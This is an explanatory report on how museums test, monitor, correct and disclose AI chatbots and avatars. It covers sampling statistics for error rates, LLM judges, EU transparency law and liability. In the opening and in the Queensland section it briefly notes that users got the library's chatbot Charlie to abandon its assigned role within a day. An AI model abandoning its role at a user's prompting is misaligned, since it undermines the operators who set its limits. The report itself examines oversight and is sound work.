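Experts can choose a museum chatbot's sources, write its rules for sensitive subjects, test it before launch, read its conversations with the public, and correct or withdraw it when something goes wrong. The teachers and veterans' representatives who tried Charlie took part only in the testing, and none of their questions exposed the weakness that pranksters found within a day.

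### Choosing the sources

Georgia Morley worked with curators at the London Transport Museum to gather documents for the talking poster, which Frederick Charles Herrick designed in 1927. According to MuseumNext's *Bringing a Museum Collection to Life with Conversational AI*, they chose database records on Herrick and the poster, histories of Underground stations, exhibition texts and stories curators had written for the website, including one about women in Art Deco posters.

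Curators who choose a chatbot's documents carefully can keep out a discredited book or an outdated attribution, but they can't prevent the model from adding statements that aren't in those documents. They are also unlikely to notice a gap, such as the lack of a document on ticket prices, until a visitor asks what a fare cost in 1927.

Software can also change documents after curators have approved them. For the Warsaw exhibition, the Academy of Fine Arts supplied documents in several languages, and GPT-4o cleaned the text and translated it into Polish. Kucia and colleagues warn that the translation may have introduced errors, mainly in specialist terms. Curators should therefore read some of the passages that the software has stored, since the model receives those instead of the originals.

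Large archives can't check every AI-written text before publishing it. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in North Dakota has about 300,000 records. Te Papa's staff needed two minutes to check an AI-written description. At that rate, one full-time archivist would need 10,000 hours, or about six years, to check all the library's records. The library instead publishes AI-written transcriptions immediately and lets archivists correct them later (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026, *The Living Library*). Archivists can start with the records the software is least confident about and compare each transcription with an image of the page.

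This works well for researchers, who can check the page if a transcription looks odd. It is riskier for *Talk to TR*, a life-size simulated Roosevelt that has answered visitors' questions aloud since July 2026. In a test on sample pages, the library's chosen model made about 13 errors per 100 characters on average, mainly because of handwriting. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, write that the avatar uses only a subset of the records that curators have reviewed, but elsewhere they write that the library doesn't withhold unreviewed records from the services that search its index. Both statements could be true if the avatar skips unreviewed records, but the paper doesn't explain how it would. If it doesn't skip them, visitors could hear transcription errors repeated in Roosevelt's voice.

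### Rules for sensitive subjects

The Canadian Museum of History's chatbot, MUSEO, answers questions about ten objects in the museum's gallery on Canada since 1914. Visitors scan a code beside an object and ask in English or French. *MUSEO* (2026), an account by the chatbot's supplier, Ask Mona, says the system was trained with the museum's internal editorial guide, which covers how to discuss Indigenous communities, gender and cultural diversity. The gallery deals with Canada's residential schools, which took Indigenous children from their families, so a careless answer could hurt survivors and their relatives. An editorial guide lets the museum's staff decide the wording in advance instead of leaving it to the supplier or the model.

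But museums write editorial guides for people, who can tell when a rule doesn't fit. The Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco uploaded a set of label texts to an AI system, along with the museums' own criteria for reviewing labels. A staff member told Wada that they tried this a couple of times and found that the AI was "too literal" and missed the nuances. A couple of attempts with an unnamed model are weak evidence, and newer models may do better. Still, a museum should test whether its chatbot applies an uploaded guide sensibly.

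At London Museum, the in-house product team writes Clio's prompts because, as Thomas explains, its members are closer to the museum's sensitivities than the developers are. One sample instruction prohibits offensive, disrespectful or outdated terms. If a visitor asks for the exact title of a Victorian print and the title contains a slur, it is unclear whether the instruction applies. Experts can write an exception for titles, but visitors will keep raising cases that nobody foresaw.

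Rules about individual words can also block harmless remarks. An early filter on the Roosevelt avatar looked for threats by searching for strings of letters such as "kill", so a phrase like "killer view" could end the session, with no way to resume it. The developers now match whole words and have the avatar change the subject instead. A historian reading the list of banned words might have missed the problem, but testing the filter on an hour of visitors' conversation would probably have revealed it.

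### Three ways to test before launch

London Museum tested Clio in three rounds. In each round, curators and collections data specialists tried it in parallel with people without specialist knowledge, and the team then revised the prompts and design. The museum told Hardaker that staff spent three to four months asking it offensive questions and checking its accuracy.

Testing a chatbot with parallel groups of specialists and non-specialists is useful because they notice different faults. A specialist can see that a brooch in the answer isn't Roman. Someone who knows nothing about brooches is more likely to notice that the answer makes no sense, and may ask questions a specialist wouldn't. The tests also helped the team decide which searches to leave to the ordinary collections page.

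Repeating the tests also matters because a small change to the prompts can badly damage answers elsewhere, which is why Thomas compares refining them to whack-a-mole. Software developers usually handle this by rerunning a fixed set of questions after every change, including those the chatbot has always answered correctly.

The London Transport Museum planned a first test with curators alone, who were to check every response for accuracy, consistency and tone. This keeps the worst mistakes away from the public, but the curators can only check responses to their own questions. At least one person from outside the curating team, Transport for London's chief data officer Lauren Sager Weinstein, also tried to make the poster fail. MuseumNext published its account before the poster's planned opening in June 2026, so the account includes no results from visitors.

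The poster is also supposed to speak 60 languages. Curators who approve an answer in English learn little about the same answer in Tamil, and few museums employ anyone who could check both the history and the Tamil.

MUSEO had the longest test of the three. According to Ask Mona, curators and digital staff spent seven months analysing its answers. The company quotes Laura Sanchini, a research director at the Canadian Museum of History, as saying that staff "carefully reviewed and tested" the content. *Canadian History Hall*, the museum's page on the galleries, invites visitors to use MUSEO to explore research by the museum's curators and mentions neither the testing nor the editorial guide.

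The length of a test is a poor measure of how thorough it was. Over seven months, a long time for ten objects, staff would have checked about 300 answers at ten questions a week, but could have checked thousands at ten an hour.

| | Clio | Talking poster | MUSEO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The museum's online collection and stories | One poster, Art Deco and London Transport history | Ten objects in one gallery |
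| Testing before launch | Three rounds with specialists and non-specialists | Curators only in the first phase | Seven months with curators and digital staff |
| Rules on sensitive matters | Prompts by the in-house product team | Microsoft's filters and a custom layer | The museum's editorial guide |
| After launch | Staff analyse stored chats | Staff can change documents while it runs | Museum staff monitor and update it |
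| Account from | Thomas, of the museum | MuseumNext, from a conference talk | Ask Mona, the supplier |

None of these accounts gives the number of answers tested or errors found. Clio's approach looks best for finding faults the staff didn't expect, because it was the only one of the three known to include non-specialists before launch. MUSEO's narrow scope makes thorough checking much more realistic.

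Experts still need to review a chatbot that uses narrow sources. Ask Mona describes MUSEO as a closed model trained only on content the museum had validated, but research on ten objects is far too little text to teach a model to write, so the model presumably learned from other text too. As with Clio, testers should include questions that the museum's texts can't answer.

### How many answers to check

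Suppose that a fraction p of a chatbot's answers contain an error, and reviewers check n answers chosen at random. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

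p ≈ 3/n

The Workers Museum's first test found no factual errors in 108 answers. If those answers had been a random sample of what visitors would hear, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.8% (3/108, the approximate 95% upper limit).

| Answers checked, all correct | Upper limit on error rate | Possible errors in 100,000 answers | Checking time at two minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
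| 30 | 10% | 10,000 | 1 hour |
| 108 | 2.8% | 2,800 | 3.6 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 100 hours |

A museum that wants to show an error rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 answers without a mistake. If reviewers find one error, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and they need roughly 4,700 answers to support the same claim. More languages require more checks. If the London Transport Museum spread 3,000 checks evenly over its poster's 60 languages, each language would get 50, and finding no errors in those 50 would only show that the error rate in that language was probably below 6%.

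The formula assumes that the answers are a random sample of those the public will receive, and that they are independent. Ten answers from one conversation are less informative than ten answers to different visitors, because a chatbot that gets a date wrong early in a conversation may repeat the error.

The limit on the error rate also holds only if reviewers notice every error, which is unlikely. A museum can estimate the share they catch by mixing in 20 answers it knows are false. If reviewers find 14, they are catching about 70% of errors, and the limit for 108 answers in which they found no errors becomes 3/(0.7 × 108), or 4.0%.

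Finally, staff can rely on earlier reviews only if the chatbot has stayed the same. A new model, prompt or set of documents can change the error rate, so a review that found no errors last year may be weak evidence that the chatbot is accurate now.

Questions written by staff break the first assumption. Curators write complete sentences about subjects they know the museum covers. In Warsaw, only 142 of 727 visitors' questions were on topic, and nearly a third reached the software incomplete. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 0.5% of on-topic questions and 8% of the others (both rates are invented). With Warsaw's mix of questions, the overall rate would be:

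(142 × 0.005 + 585 × 0.08) / 727 ≈ 6.5%

If staff tested the chatbot with 300 on-topic questions, they would probably find one or two errors. They might reasonably conclude that it was nearly always right, although visitors would get a wrong answer to about one in 15 questions.

A random sample can contain very few of the questions that matter most. If one question in a thousand concerns genocide, a sample of 3,000 will include about three. A memorial should collect a few hundred questions on that subject and test the chatbot on them separately. It shouldn't combine those results with the random sample to get one error rate, because that would give a rare subject far more weight than it has in real conversations.

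### Reading the conversations

After launch, staff can review visitors' real questions instead of guessing what they will ask. London Museum keeps anonymised chats with its chatbot, Clio, for up to 90 days and analyses them regularly. A random sample of such chats gives reviewers questions they couldn't have written themselves. Staff can also find gaps in the sources by looking for subjects that many visitors ask about but the chatbot can't discuss.

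Long conversations can also be worth reading for the visitor's objections. Hardaker reports that in the 98-exchange conversation about Irish identity, the visitor sometimes challenged Clio and disagreed with its conclusions. A specialist reading it can judge whether the visitor had found a mistake or whether Clio had presented one side of an argument as settled.

The Roosevelt library stores more detail but keeps it for only 30 days. Its records include the visitor's words, the model's reply, information about what the search retrieved and the safety filters' results. A reviewer can often use the retrieval information to tell whether a false statement came from a bad transcription, a poor search or the model itself.

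The library doesn't keep audio recordings, however. If the speech recognition software misheard a question, the reviewer will see only the misheard version and may not understand why the visitor seemed annoyed by the answer. This drawback may be acceptable, because not keeping recordings protects visitors' privacy.

The number of conversations is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues report close to 5,000 visitors in the avatar's first two weeks. If each had received a single answer, checking them all at two minutes each would have taken about 167 hours, more than two full-time reviewers could do in those two weeks. Reviewers therefore have to sample. Their sample can include conversations that contain a complaint, a refusal or a mention of suicide, but they should also read a random selection, because searching for warning signs finds only the kinds of problems someone anticipated.

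A teacher in a classroom can correct a chatbot on the spot, but a curator usually reads the conversation days later, too late to help a visitor who has gone home with a wrong answer. If the visitor believed a false statement, nothing in the record will look unusual, so only a reviewer who knows the subject will spot the error.

### Correcting and withdrawing

London Transport Museum staff can drag new documents into the poster's knowledge base while it is talking to visitors. If someone points out a wrong opening date for a station, a curator could add the right one within hours. But adding a document doesn't remove the old one, and the search may retrieve both. Staff can also add mistakes just as quickly. MuseumNext doesn't mention a second person having to approve uploads, and if anyone can add an unchecked file after launch, much of the effort a museum put into months of testing is wasted.

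The Roosevelt library handles corrections more cautiously. When an archivist edits a transcription, the software saves a new version, keeps the original and records who changed what. Archivists can also withdraw a single record from the search. These measures fix errors that come from a record, but not errors the model learned in training, which need a new instruction or a block on the reply.

Curators there can also rewrite the avatar's instructions without a developer, but the changes apply only to sessions that start afterwards. The exhibit runs one session all day for many visitors, so staff may have to restart it for a correction to take effect.

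Software can detect some failures without human help. Several programs monitor the avatar and restart it if the picture freezes or the language model stops responding, but none of them checks facts. Another model reviews the avatar's words as it speaks, but by default it doesn't block anything, because the developers consider it a failure of the exhibit if the Roosevelt avatar falls silent. It is reasonable to let a clumsy joke through for that reason, but much less reasonable to let through a false statement about a massacre.

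Staff on duty need to know which errors can wait until Monday and which justify switching the chatbot off. It is better to decide this before launch, because a gallery attendant who hears an appalling answer on a Saturday afternoon may not be able to reach the curator and may hesitate to close a popular exhibit without permission.

### What experts disagree about and what they miss

Curators can disagree about whether an answer is wrong. Studies of disagreement among experts are easier to find in law than in museums. In *LEXam* (2025), which tests AI models on law exams, three experts marked the same 50 answers. Their marks had a correlation of 0.70 and a weighted kappa of 0.49. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *LEXam* calls the agreement substantial, although 0.49 is moderate on a widely used scale.

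A simpler version of kappa shows why plain percentages can mislead. Suppose two curators each reject 10 of the same 100 answers, and only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 90 answers, which sounds excellent. But two people who each rejected 10% at random would agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

One curator accepted half of the answers that the other considered wrong. If only one of them had reviewed the chatbot, the museum would have corrected a different set of answers.

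Some disagreement comes from statements that no document can settle. Reviewers of a chatbot that discussed paintings, described in *WhiteTesseract* (2026), marked remarks about things like an artist's emotions as "unverifiable". They decided their marks by consensus, which is sensible but doesn't show how often they disagreed at first. Museums can keep that information by having two people mark answers separately before discussing them.

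The simulated Roosevelt produces unverifiable statements by design. When a visitor asks about social media, the software finds a parallel from his lifetime, and the avatar explains that newspapers were his "bully pulpit". Historians can check how Roosevelt used the press, but not what he would have thought of social media. Curators had to approve the avatar's historical restraint before it opened, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how faithful its answers are or how often they are anachronistic.

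Experts also care about different things from visitors. *'Chattable' Avatars* (Jiang, Qin and Finnegan) describes a one-day workshop at the Bath Assembly Rooms about an avatar of an eighteenth-century master of ceremonies. The participants included two curators, three volunteers and two governance and technology staff. When they mapped out a visit, the curators' side of the map covered the quality of the information, while the visitors' side covered the interaction and practical matters such as Wi-Fi.

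The group then invented visitors. Simon tries to push the avatar to its limits and posts a photo of it, Sumie-Lee asks where to eat in Bath, and Margaret, a retired teacher, asks whether it can find a husband for her daughter. Staff can write better test questions this way with little effort. However, no real visitors took part, and one curator called it vital to test the avatar with a diverse audience before introducing it.

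A charming character can sway expert reviewers too. The two educators at the Workers Museum were worried about misinformation but still preferred the persona that made things up most freely.

No curator is an expert on a museum's whole collection. The chatbot Clio answers questions about both Roman jewellery and the suffragettes, and a curator who can judge an answer on one subject may be no better than an educated visitor at judging an answer on the other. A museum can send each answer to the right specialist, but this takes more organisation and leaves some subjects without a reviewer. Specialists also have limited time for reviewing because they have exhibitions to prepare and loans to arrange. Most people will also check an answer less carefully after reading 200 correct ones in a row.

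### Sharing the work with language models

An LLM can read thousands of conversations overnight, and *LEXam* offers encouraging evidence for using LLMs to mark answers. The researchers left out one expert at a time and compared that expert's marks, and those of a panel of LLM judges, with the average of the other two experts' marks. The panel was closer to that average than the omitted expert in all three comparisons.

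This suggests that the panel marked about as well as one of the lawyers, but the lawyers agreed only moderately with each other. The exam questions also came with reference answers. A curator reviewing a visitor's question about an obscure object seldom has one, and without it an LLM judge must rely on the retrieved passages or on what it learned in training. If it learned the same legend as the chatbot, it will mark the legend as correct.

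Museums rarely have three experts available, but *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a version of its test that needs only one. The expert, the LLM and some non-experts all mark the same answers, and the test measures whether the LLM agrees with the expert more closely than the non-experts do. If the LLM matches the curator on 85 of 100 answers and a volunteer matches her on 80, the museum has some reason to use the LLM in place of the volunteer, but not in place of the curator.

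Simple agreement can also be misleading. If only 5 of the 100 answers are wrong, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect curator on 95. The museum needs to measure separately how many of the wrong answers the judge caught, and the sample needs enough wrong answers to make that possible.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on AI model training, warns that if experts mark inconsistently, both their marks and any test of an LLM judge against those marks are unreliable. It recommends checking the marking instructions for gaps before using expensive expert time. A museum's instructions would have to specify whether a rounded date counts as an error and how to mark a comment about an artist's feelings.

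The most promising arrangement is to have an LLM judge flag suspicious answers for experts to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones (these rates are again invented). It would flag 90 + 495 = 585 answers. An expert could read those in about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000.

Ten errors would remain among the 9,415 answers that the judge passed. If the expert read 300 of those answers at random, the chance of finding none of the ten errors would be about 73%. By the 3/n rule, finding none would show only that the judge had probably missed fewer than about 94 errors. The judge would still save a great deal of work, but the museum couldn't use it to determine how accurate the chatbot is.

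### Named stewards

In *When Historical Figures Speak Again, Stewardship Cannot End at Launch* (September 2026), Hardaker argued that each simulated historical figure should have named stewards and continuing curatorial review. The article is sponsored content from Ailias, a company that makes such figures and has an interest in persuading museums that good management can make them trustworthy.

The article's central argument is still good. Curators can approve every word of a recording before an exhibition opens, but they cannot approve every chatbot answer in advance because visitors can always ask something new. The article also discusses how to handle sources that disagree and how much influence a family's account should have. New research can reopen both questions years later, when the original project team may have left.

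Museums also have practical reasons to name someone responsible for review. The Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco were paying about $10 a month for AI translation and text-to-speech. A staff member told Wada that they hadn't worked out who would check the translated audio, how quickly or at what cost. Even one hour of checking a month would probably cost more than the tool. If nobody is assigned this work, staff with other deadlines will tend to put it off.

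A steward doesn't have to know the whole collection. He or she keeps the test questions, reads a regular sample of answers, sends doubtful ones to the right specialist and repeats the tests after every change, including changes that a supplier makes without being asked. In an hour a week, a steward could read 30 answers, which is enough to notice a large rise in errors quickly but not a small one. If an update pushed the error rate up to 10%, that week's sample would have a 96% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 26%, and the steward would need about ten weeks of samples to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

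Naming one person as steward may let everyone else stop paying attention, or give the museum somebody to blame. Stewards need a deputy to cover holidays, time reserved for this work, and the authority to switch the chatbot off without the marketing department's agreement. Small museums may find this hard to provide. One that can't spare an hour a week would be safer with answers that people have approved in advance.

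## Disclosure, visitor trust and responsibility for errors

Experts can check only some of a chatbot's answers, so visitors will receive some wrong ones. Whether visitors notice the errors depends partly on how much they trust the museum and on what it tells them about the chatbot.

### What Americans want museums to tell them

The American Alliance of Museums' *AI in Museums and Community Trust*, published in March 2026, draws on two surveys. One, the 2025 Annual Survey of Museum-Goers, had 98,904 respondents from 202 museums. Some respondents raised AI when explaining why they did or didn't trust museums, although the open question didn't mention it. They worried that AI would make mistakes, replace staff and use artists' work without permission, and that museums wouldn't disclose their use of it. The Alliance doesn't report how many people wrote about AI, so the comments don't show how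 common these worries are.

The percentages come from a January 2026 follow-up survey of 2,045 US adults, including people who rarely visit museums. Respondents chose the statement closest to what they expected.

| Expectation | Share |
| --- | --- |
| "I expect human beings to develop all content from museums" | 43% |
| Staff may use AI for emails and general website text, but not for exhibition text | 29% |
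| Staff may use AI to brainstorm ideas for exhibition text, but not to write it | 19% |
| Staff may use AI whenever they want, including in exhibitions | 9% |

The Alliance adds the first two rows and concludes that over 70% want no AI at all in exhibitions. *AI can strengthen human connections to museums, report suggests* (Ontiveros Valdes, 2026) repeats the figure. But the statement in the second row rules out only AI-written exhibition text, and some people who chose it might have accepted brainstorming. Adding the first three rows supports a safer conclusion, that 91% didn't want AI to write exhibition text.

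In answer to a separate question, 45% of respondents said they wanted to know every time a museum uses AI to write content. Another 36% wanted to know about things like exhibitions but not emails, and the remaining 19% said they didn't need to know.

Both questions concern text that staff produce with AI and then publish. A museum can't assume that visitors will judge a gallery chatbot more favourably, because it also produces AI-written text for them. Still, someone who dislikes an AI-written label might enjoy asking questions of a chatbot that speaks as a sculpture.

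### Why visitors accept a machine's mistakes

People who want to know about AI don't necessarily check what it tells them. The museum visitors who saw a program label a spear as a flute knew that the labels came from a computer, yet many missed the errors or made excuses for them. *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024), the original account of the experiment, compares this with the emotion-detection study, in which visitors explained their feelings in ways that fit the system's results.

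The researchers say they can only speculate about the reasons. University researchers presented the system in a museum, an institution that people trust. Hyperallergic's *Trust in US Museums Grows Across Party Lines, Survey Finds* reports that this trust is increasing in the United States among supporters of both parties. Visitors may extend it to a chatbot that has not been shown to be reliable.

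The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate trust in AI from trust in the museum. Researchers could show the same wrong labels on a museum's website and on an anonymous one, and tell half of each group that a volunteer had written them. If visitors believed the volunteer just as readily, the cause would be ordinary politeness or inattention rather than special trust in AI.

Research outside museums suggests that an AI label can increase trust. *If These Walls Could Talk* cites a finance study in which people relied too much on advice simply because they knew it came from AI, but also studies in which people valued art less after learning that AI had made it. A museum therefore can't assume that an AI label on a screen will make visitors more careful.

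### Which kinds of disclosure change behaviour

Museums can give a general warning, link each answer to a source, state how certain the answer is, or mark which words come from the record and which the model composed. Experiments in other settings have tested versions of the first three, mostly with people answering factual or reasoning questions online.

A general warning is the cheapest form of disclosure and probably the least useful, because a visitor who reads "AI can make mistakes" still can't tell which answers are wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems and visual estimates. They tested three ways to discourage blind trust, including a disclaimer. These reduced reliance on bad advice but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

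Source links can make people less likely to rely on a chatbot's wrong answers, at least when they have a reason to get the answer right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Supporting explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Museum chatbots that give long, eloquent replies may therefore make visitors more likely to accept errors.

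Outside experiments, few people open the sources that AI answers link to. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked a source in an AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Quoting the record beside a chatbot's answer would let visitors see the source without clicking a link.

Statements of doubt can also help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But…"* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

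A museum can get this benefit only if the chatbot expresses doubt when its answers are likely to be wrong, and models that readily guess often sound sure of their guesses. Visitors may also misread doubt expressed by a character chatbot. If a simulated Van Gogh says "I'm not sure", a visitor may conclude that the painter had forgotten, when in fact no letter mentions the subject.

A chatbot could show visitors which of its words come from the historical record and which are invented, but nobody appears to have tested this in museums. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft, in which people compared cars using a chatbot that got some facts wrong. Colour highlighting based on the model's confidence made them much more likely to spot the errors. A museum could put quotations from letters in one colour and generated sentences in another. In a spoken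 exhibit, an actor could read the letters and a clearly different voice could read everything else.

Løvlie identifies the AI-generated text in his own chapter, which ends with a cheerful paragraph by ChatGPT. He introduces the paragraph as ChatGPT's, and in a footnote he describes the prompt and states that no other passage is AI-generated. Readers can therefore discount that paragraph without doubting the rest.

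*'Chattable' Avatars* discusses a proposal to present simulated historical figures as performers instead of factual authorities, as long as the museum makes the role clear. This wouldn't suit a simulated Van Gogh that answers questions about his injury, because visitors reasonably expect the museum to have checked those facts.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted shortly before that date, postponed only certain Article 50 duties, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* specifies that the only grace period was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. It covered systems already on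 the market before 2 August and ended on 2 December. The duty to tell visitors about a chatbot was not delayed.

A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A museum that hires a software company to build a chatbot and launches it under the museum's name is a provider. A software company that sells a finished chatbot under its own brand is also a provider.

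The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the most detailed account of what a museum has to do, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. Visitors must be told that they are interacting with an AI system no later than their first interaction, in a form that children can understand if children are likely to use the chatbot. Saying so only in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or posting a general statement that the website uses AI.

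For spoken chatbots, the Commission suggests an announcement at the start. At the Theodore Roosevelt library, one session runs all day for many visitors, so only the first visitor would hear it. A European museum with a similar exhibit would need a permanent sign or an announcement for each visitor.

Providers can omit the notice when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly, so it may not cover a talking statue. Visitors who know that the statue isn't alive may still assume that a curator recorded its answers.

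When a service mixes text by people with AI-generated replies, the guidelines require disclosure on each AI-generated reply. Museums that run such a service therefore already need a way to mark which text is which. The Commission also warns of "banner blindness", where people stop paying attention to a notice they see too often.

The Act also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. A deepfake is realistic AI-generated sound, image or video that falsely appears authentic. The Commission's examples include digital replicas of dead actors. A dead artist's cloned voice could qualify if visitors might mistake it for an old recording. A talking sculpture probably wouldn't, since the Commission excludes a video of mice arguing about cheese, but it would still need the ordinary chatbot notice.

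Works that are evidently artistic or fictional can disclose a deepfake more discreetly, so that the disclosure doesn't spoil the work. But the Commission says the standard labelling rules apply when content is both creative and informative. A museum that presents a simulated painter as a performance but also uses it to teach visitors about the painter's life probably can't rely on the lighter rule.

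The Act is less strict about AI-written text that the museum publishes. The museum does not have to disclose the use of AI if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the text's substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A museum can therefore have AI draft a wall label and a curator correct it without being legally required to tell visitors, although most of the Americans surveyed would want to know.

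National authorities enforce most of these rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for EU institutions, so it would oversee the Parliament's Archibot. None of these Article 50 duties requires a chatbot's answers to be correct, so a museum could comply with them even if its chatbot often gave visitors wrong dates.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

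Three organisations may have contributed to any error made by the chatbot at the Peranakan Museum in Singapore, where visitors scan codes to talk with objects such as an embroidered blouse and a porcelain jar. The museum approved the content, Ask Mona built the tool, and OpenAI was a partner in the project. Dreazen (2025), in *Living Histories*, an article for OpenAI's own forum, describes careful training intended to make every conversation "wholly accurate". No supplier can guarantee complete accuracy for an LLM, and if a museum promises it, visitors have a reason to stop checking the chatbot's answers.

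| Error | Likely cause | Who can fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong date that is also in the catalogue | The institution's record | The institution |
| A correct record that the chatbot never found | The search software | The software supplier |
| An invented detail that no record contains | The model, or weak instructions and checks | The supplier, by adding a check or changing the model |
| Last year's ticket price | A document nobody updated | The institution, or the supplier if it controls the documents |

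Visitors can't see what caused an error and have no contract with the model company. They asked the museum, so the museum should answer them and then settle with its suppliers who pays to fix the error.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

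This was a small claim in one province, and it involved a measurable loss. A museum visitor who pays for a taxi to an entrance that the chatbot wrongly described as step-free might have a similar complaint. A visitor whom the chatbot misinforms about a massacre usually has no financial loss to claim, so the museum needs its own procedure for such errors.

### The Queensland library's principles

The State Library of Queensland approved its *Use of Generative AI Principles* in June 2024, two months after users got the library's chatbot, Charlie, to abandon its role. Under the principles, staff must be able to "explain, justify, and take ownership" of advice or decisions that AI helped them with. Products for the public should also identify how and why the library has used AI.

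The accountability rule works well for a librarian who drafts advice with AI and reads it before sending it. It fits Charlie less well, because the chatbot answers without staff review. The library would have to name someone responsible for the chatbot as a whole to cover such answers, like the stewards proposed for simulated historical figures. The National Library of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* provides for an accountable official and a steering committee of senior staff, but they oversee all the library's AI and are unlikely to read a particular chatbot's conversations.

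The principle of contestability, which is more unusual, calls for easy ways for users to question or correct what AI produces. The State Library of Queensland lists a feature for sending feedback and reporting issues among Charlie's functions, so the principle has some practical effect. But the principles set no deadline for a reply and don't specify who decides whether the user is right. Contestability also depends on users noticing the error, and many visitors in the labelling experiment didn't. A descendant who knows that a soldier died in 1917 can report a wrong date that a twelve-year-old probably wouldn't notice.

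The State Library of Queensland already has a policy for handling requests to change an item's availability or catalogue description, listed in its *Policies and guidelines*. If the library treated disputed chatbot answers the same way, a named person would have to assess each complaint and tell the user the outcome.

The principles also forbid the library from giving clients' personal information to generative AI products. Staff can follow this rule when they choose the documents, but they can't stop a user from typing a grandfather's name and illness into Charlie. The software has to send those words to a model to get a reply. A short warning beside the text box would protect users better than a rule for staff.

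### Records, suppliers and sales

Museums keep conversations so that staff can review them, but they also have other uses for the records. Thomas, of London Museum, told Hardaker that visitors' conversations would reveal new things about "how people behave and how their brains work". People who asked Clio about Roman jewellery may not expect to take part in that kind of research, so a privacy notice should mention it.

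A museum's chatbot supplier and the model company may also keep copies of visitors' conversations, and a court can stop them from deleting those copies. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted, including many that reached its models through other companies' software. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September. The order might have prevented a museum from keeping a promise to delete visitors' conversations within 30 days. Museums should promise only what their contracts allow and, where possible, delete names before conversations leave their own systems.

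Contractors need the same rules as staff. The State Library of Queensland's *Privacy Principles Policy* (2025) covers both, so it still applies when an outside company runs the chatbot.

Some products collect data on visitors to sell them things. In October 2026 Ehab Deraz, the founder of World Retina, told American museums that the company's Guida app records "what people explore, skip, how long they stay and which language they speak". According to Schrader, Deraz said that "the tour itself becomes a revenue channel". If the museum chooses, the guide can describe a painting and then mention that the shop sells a copy, or wait to do so until the visitor has shown more interest, for instance by listening to the whole recording.

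Deraz didn't name any museum that uses Guida, so this describes what the app can do, not what visitors have experienced. Museums have long sold postcards, and many depend on the income, but a shop is visibly separate from the gallery. Guida uses the same voice to explain a painting and to sell the print. It also has a children's persona, the Playful Pal, and a child is less likely to recognise a sales pitch from a friendly guide.

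A commercial motive can be harder to spot in a recommendation than in an advertisement. A museum could have a guide that suggests which painting to see next favour those with prints for sale, and visitors would have no way to tell. There is no evidence that Guida does this. A museum can prevent it by keeping shop data out of the system that chooses the route. It can also put offers on a separate screen and turn them off for children and in rooms about war or genocide.

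Guida converses and rewords the curators' material in "companion mode", but reads their text exactly as written when the mode is off. To help with disclosure, the screen could show visitors whether they are hearing the curators' own words or a rewording.

World Retina is also listed as the seller of an app for Bellevue Arts Museum in Washington state. The museum sold its building in 2026 and moved its offices to a college in September. When Schrader downloaded the app in October, it still showed the old building above a button to start a tour. Here the supplier was still in business, but nobody had withdrawn the guide to galleries the museum had left.

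Løvlie notes that some earlier museum chatbots are no longer accessible. A supplier may close or change hands, as Charlie's developer did, or a model company may withdraw the model a chatbot depends on. Museums should keep their own copies of the chatbot's documents, system prompt and test questions in ordinary file formats, so that another supplier can rebuild it. Contracts should require suppliers to give notice before replacing the model, so that staff can repeat their tests.

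### The Living Museum

Even if a museum follows every rule for its own chatbots, someone else can build one that speaks as the museum's objects. Jonathan Talmi, an independent AI engineer, built *The Living Museum* from the British Museum's online records without the museum's help. Museums + Heritage's *AI project allows for ‘chat’ with British Museum objects* puts the number of objects at 1.2 million. In AI Tinkerers' *Living Museum*, Talmi says he copied 2.5 million records from the museum's site. Neither account explains the difference.

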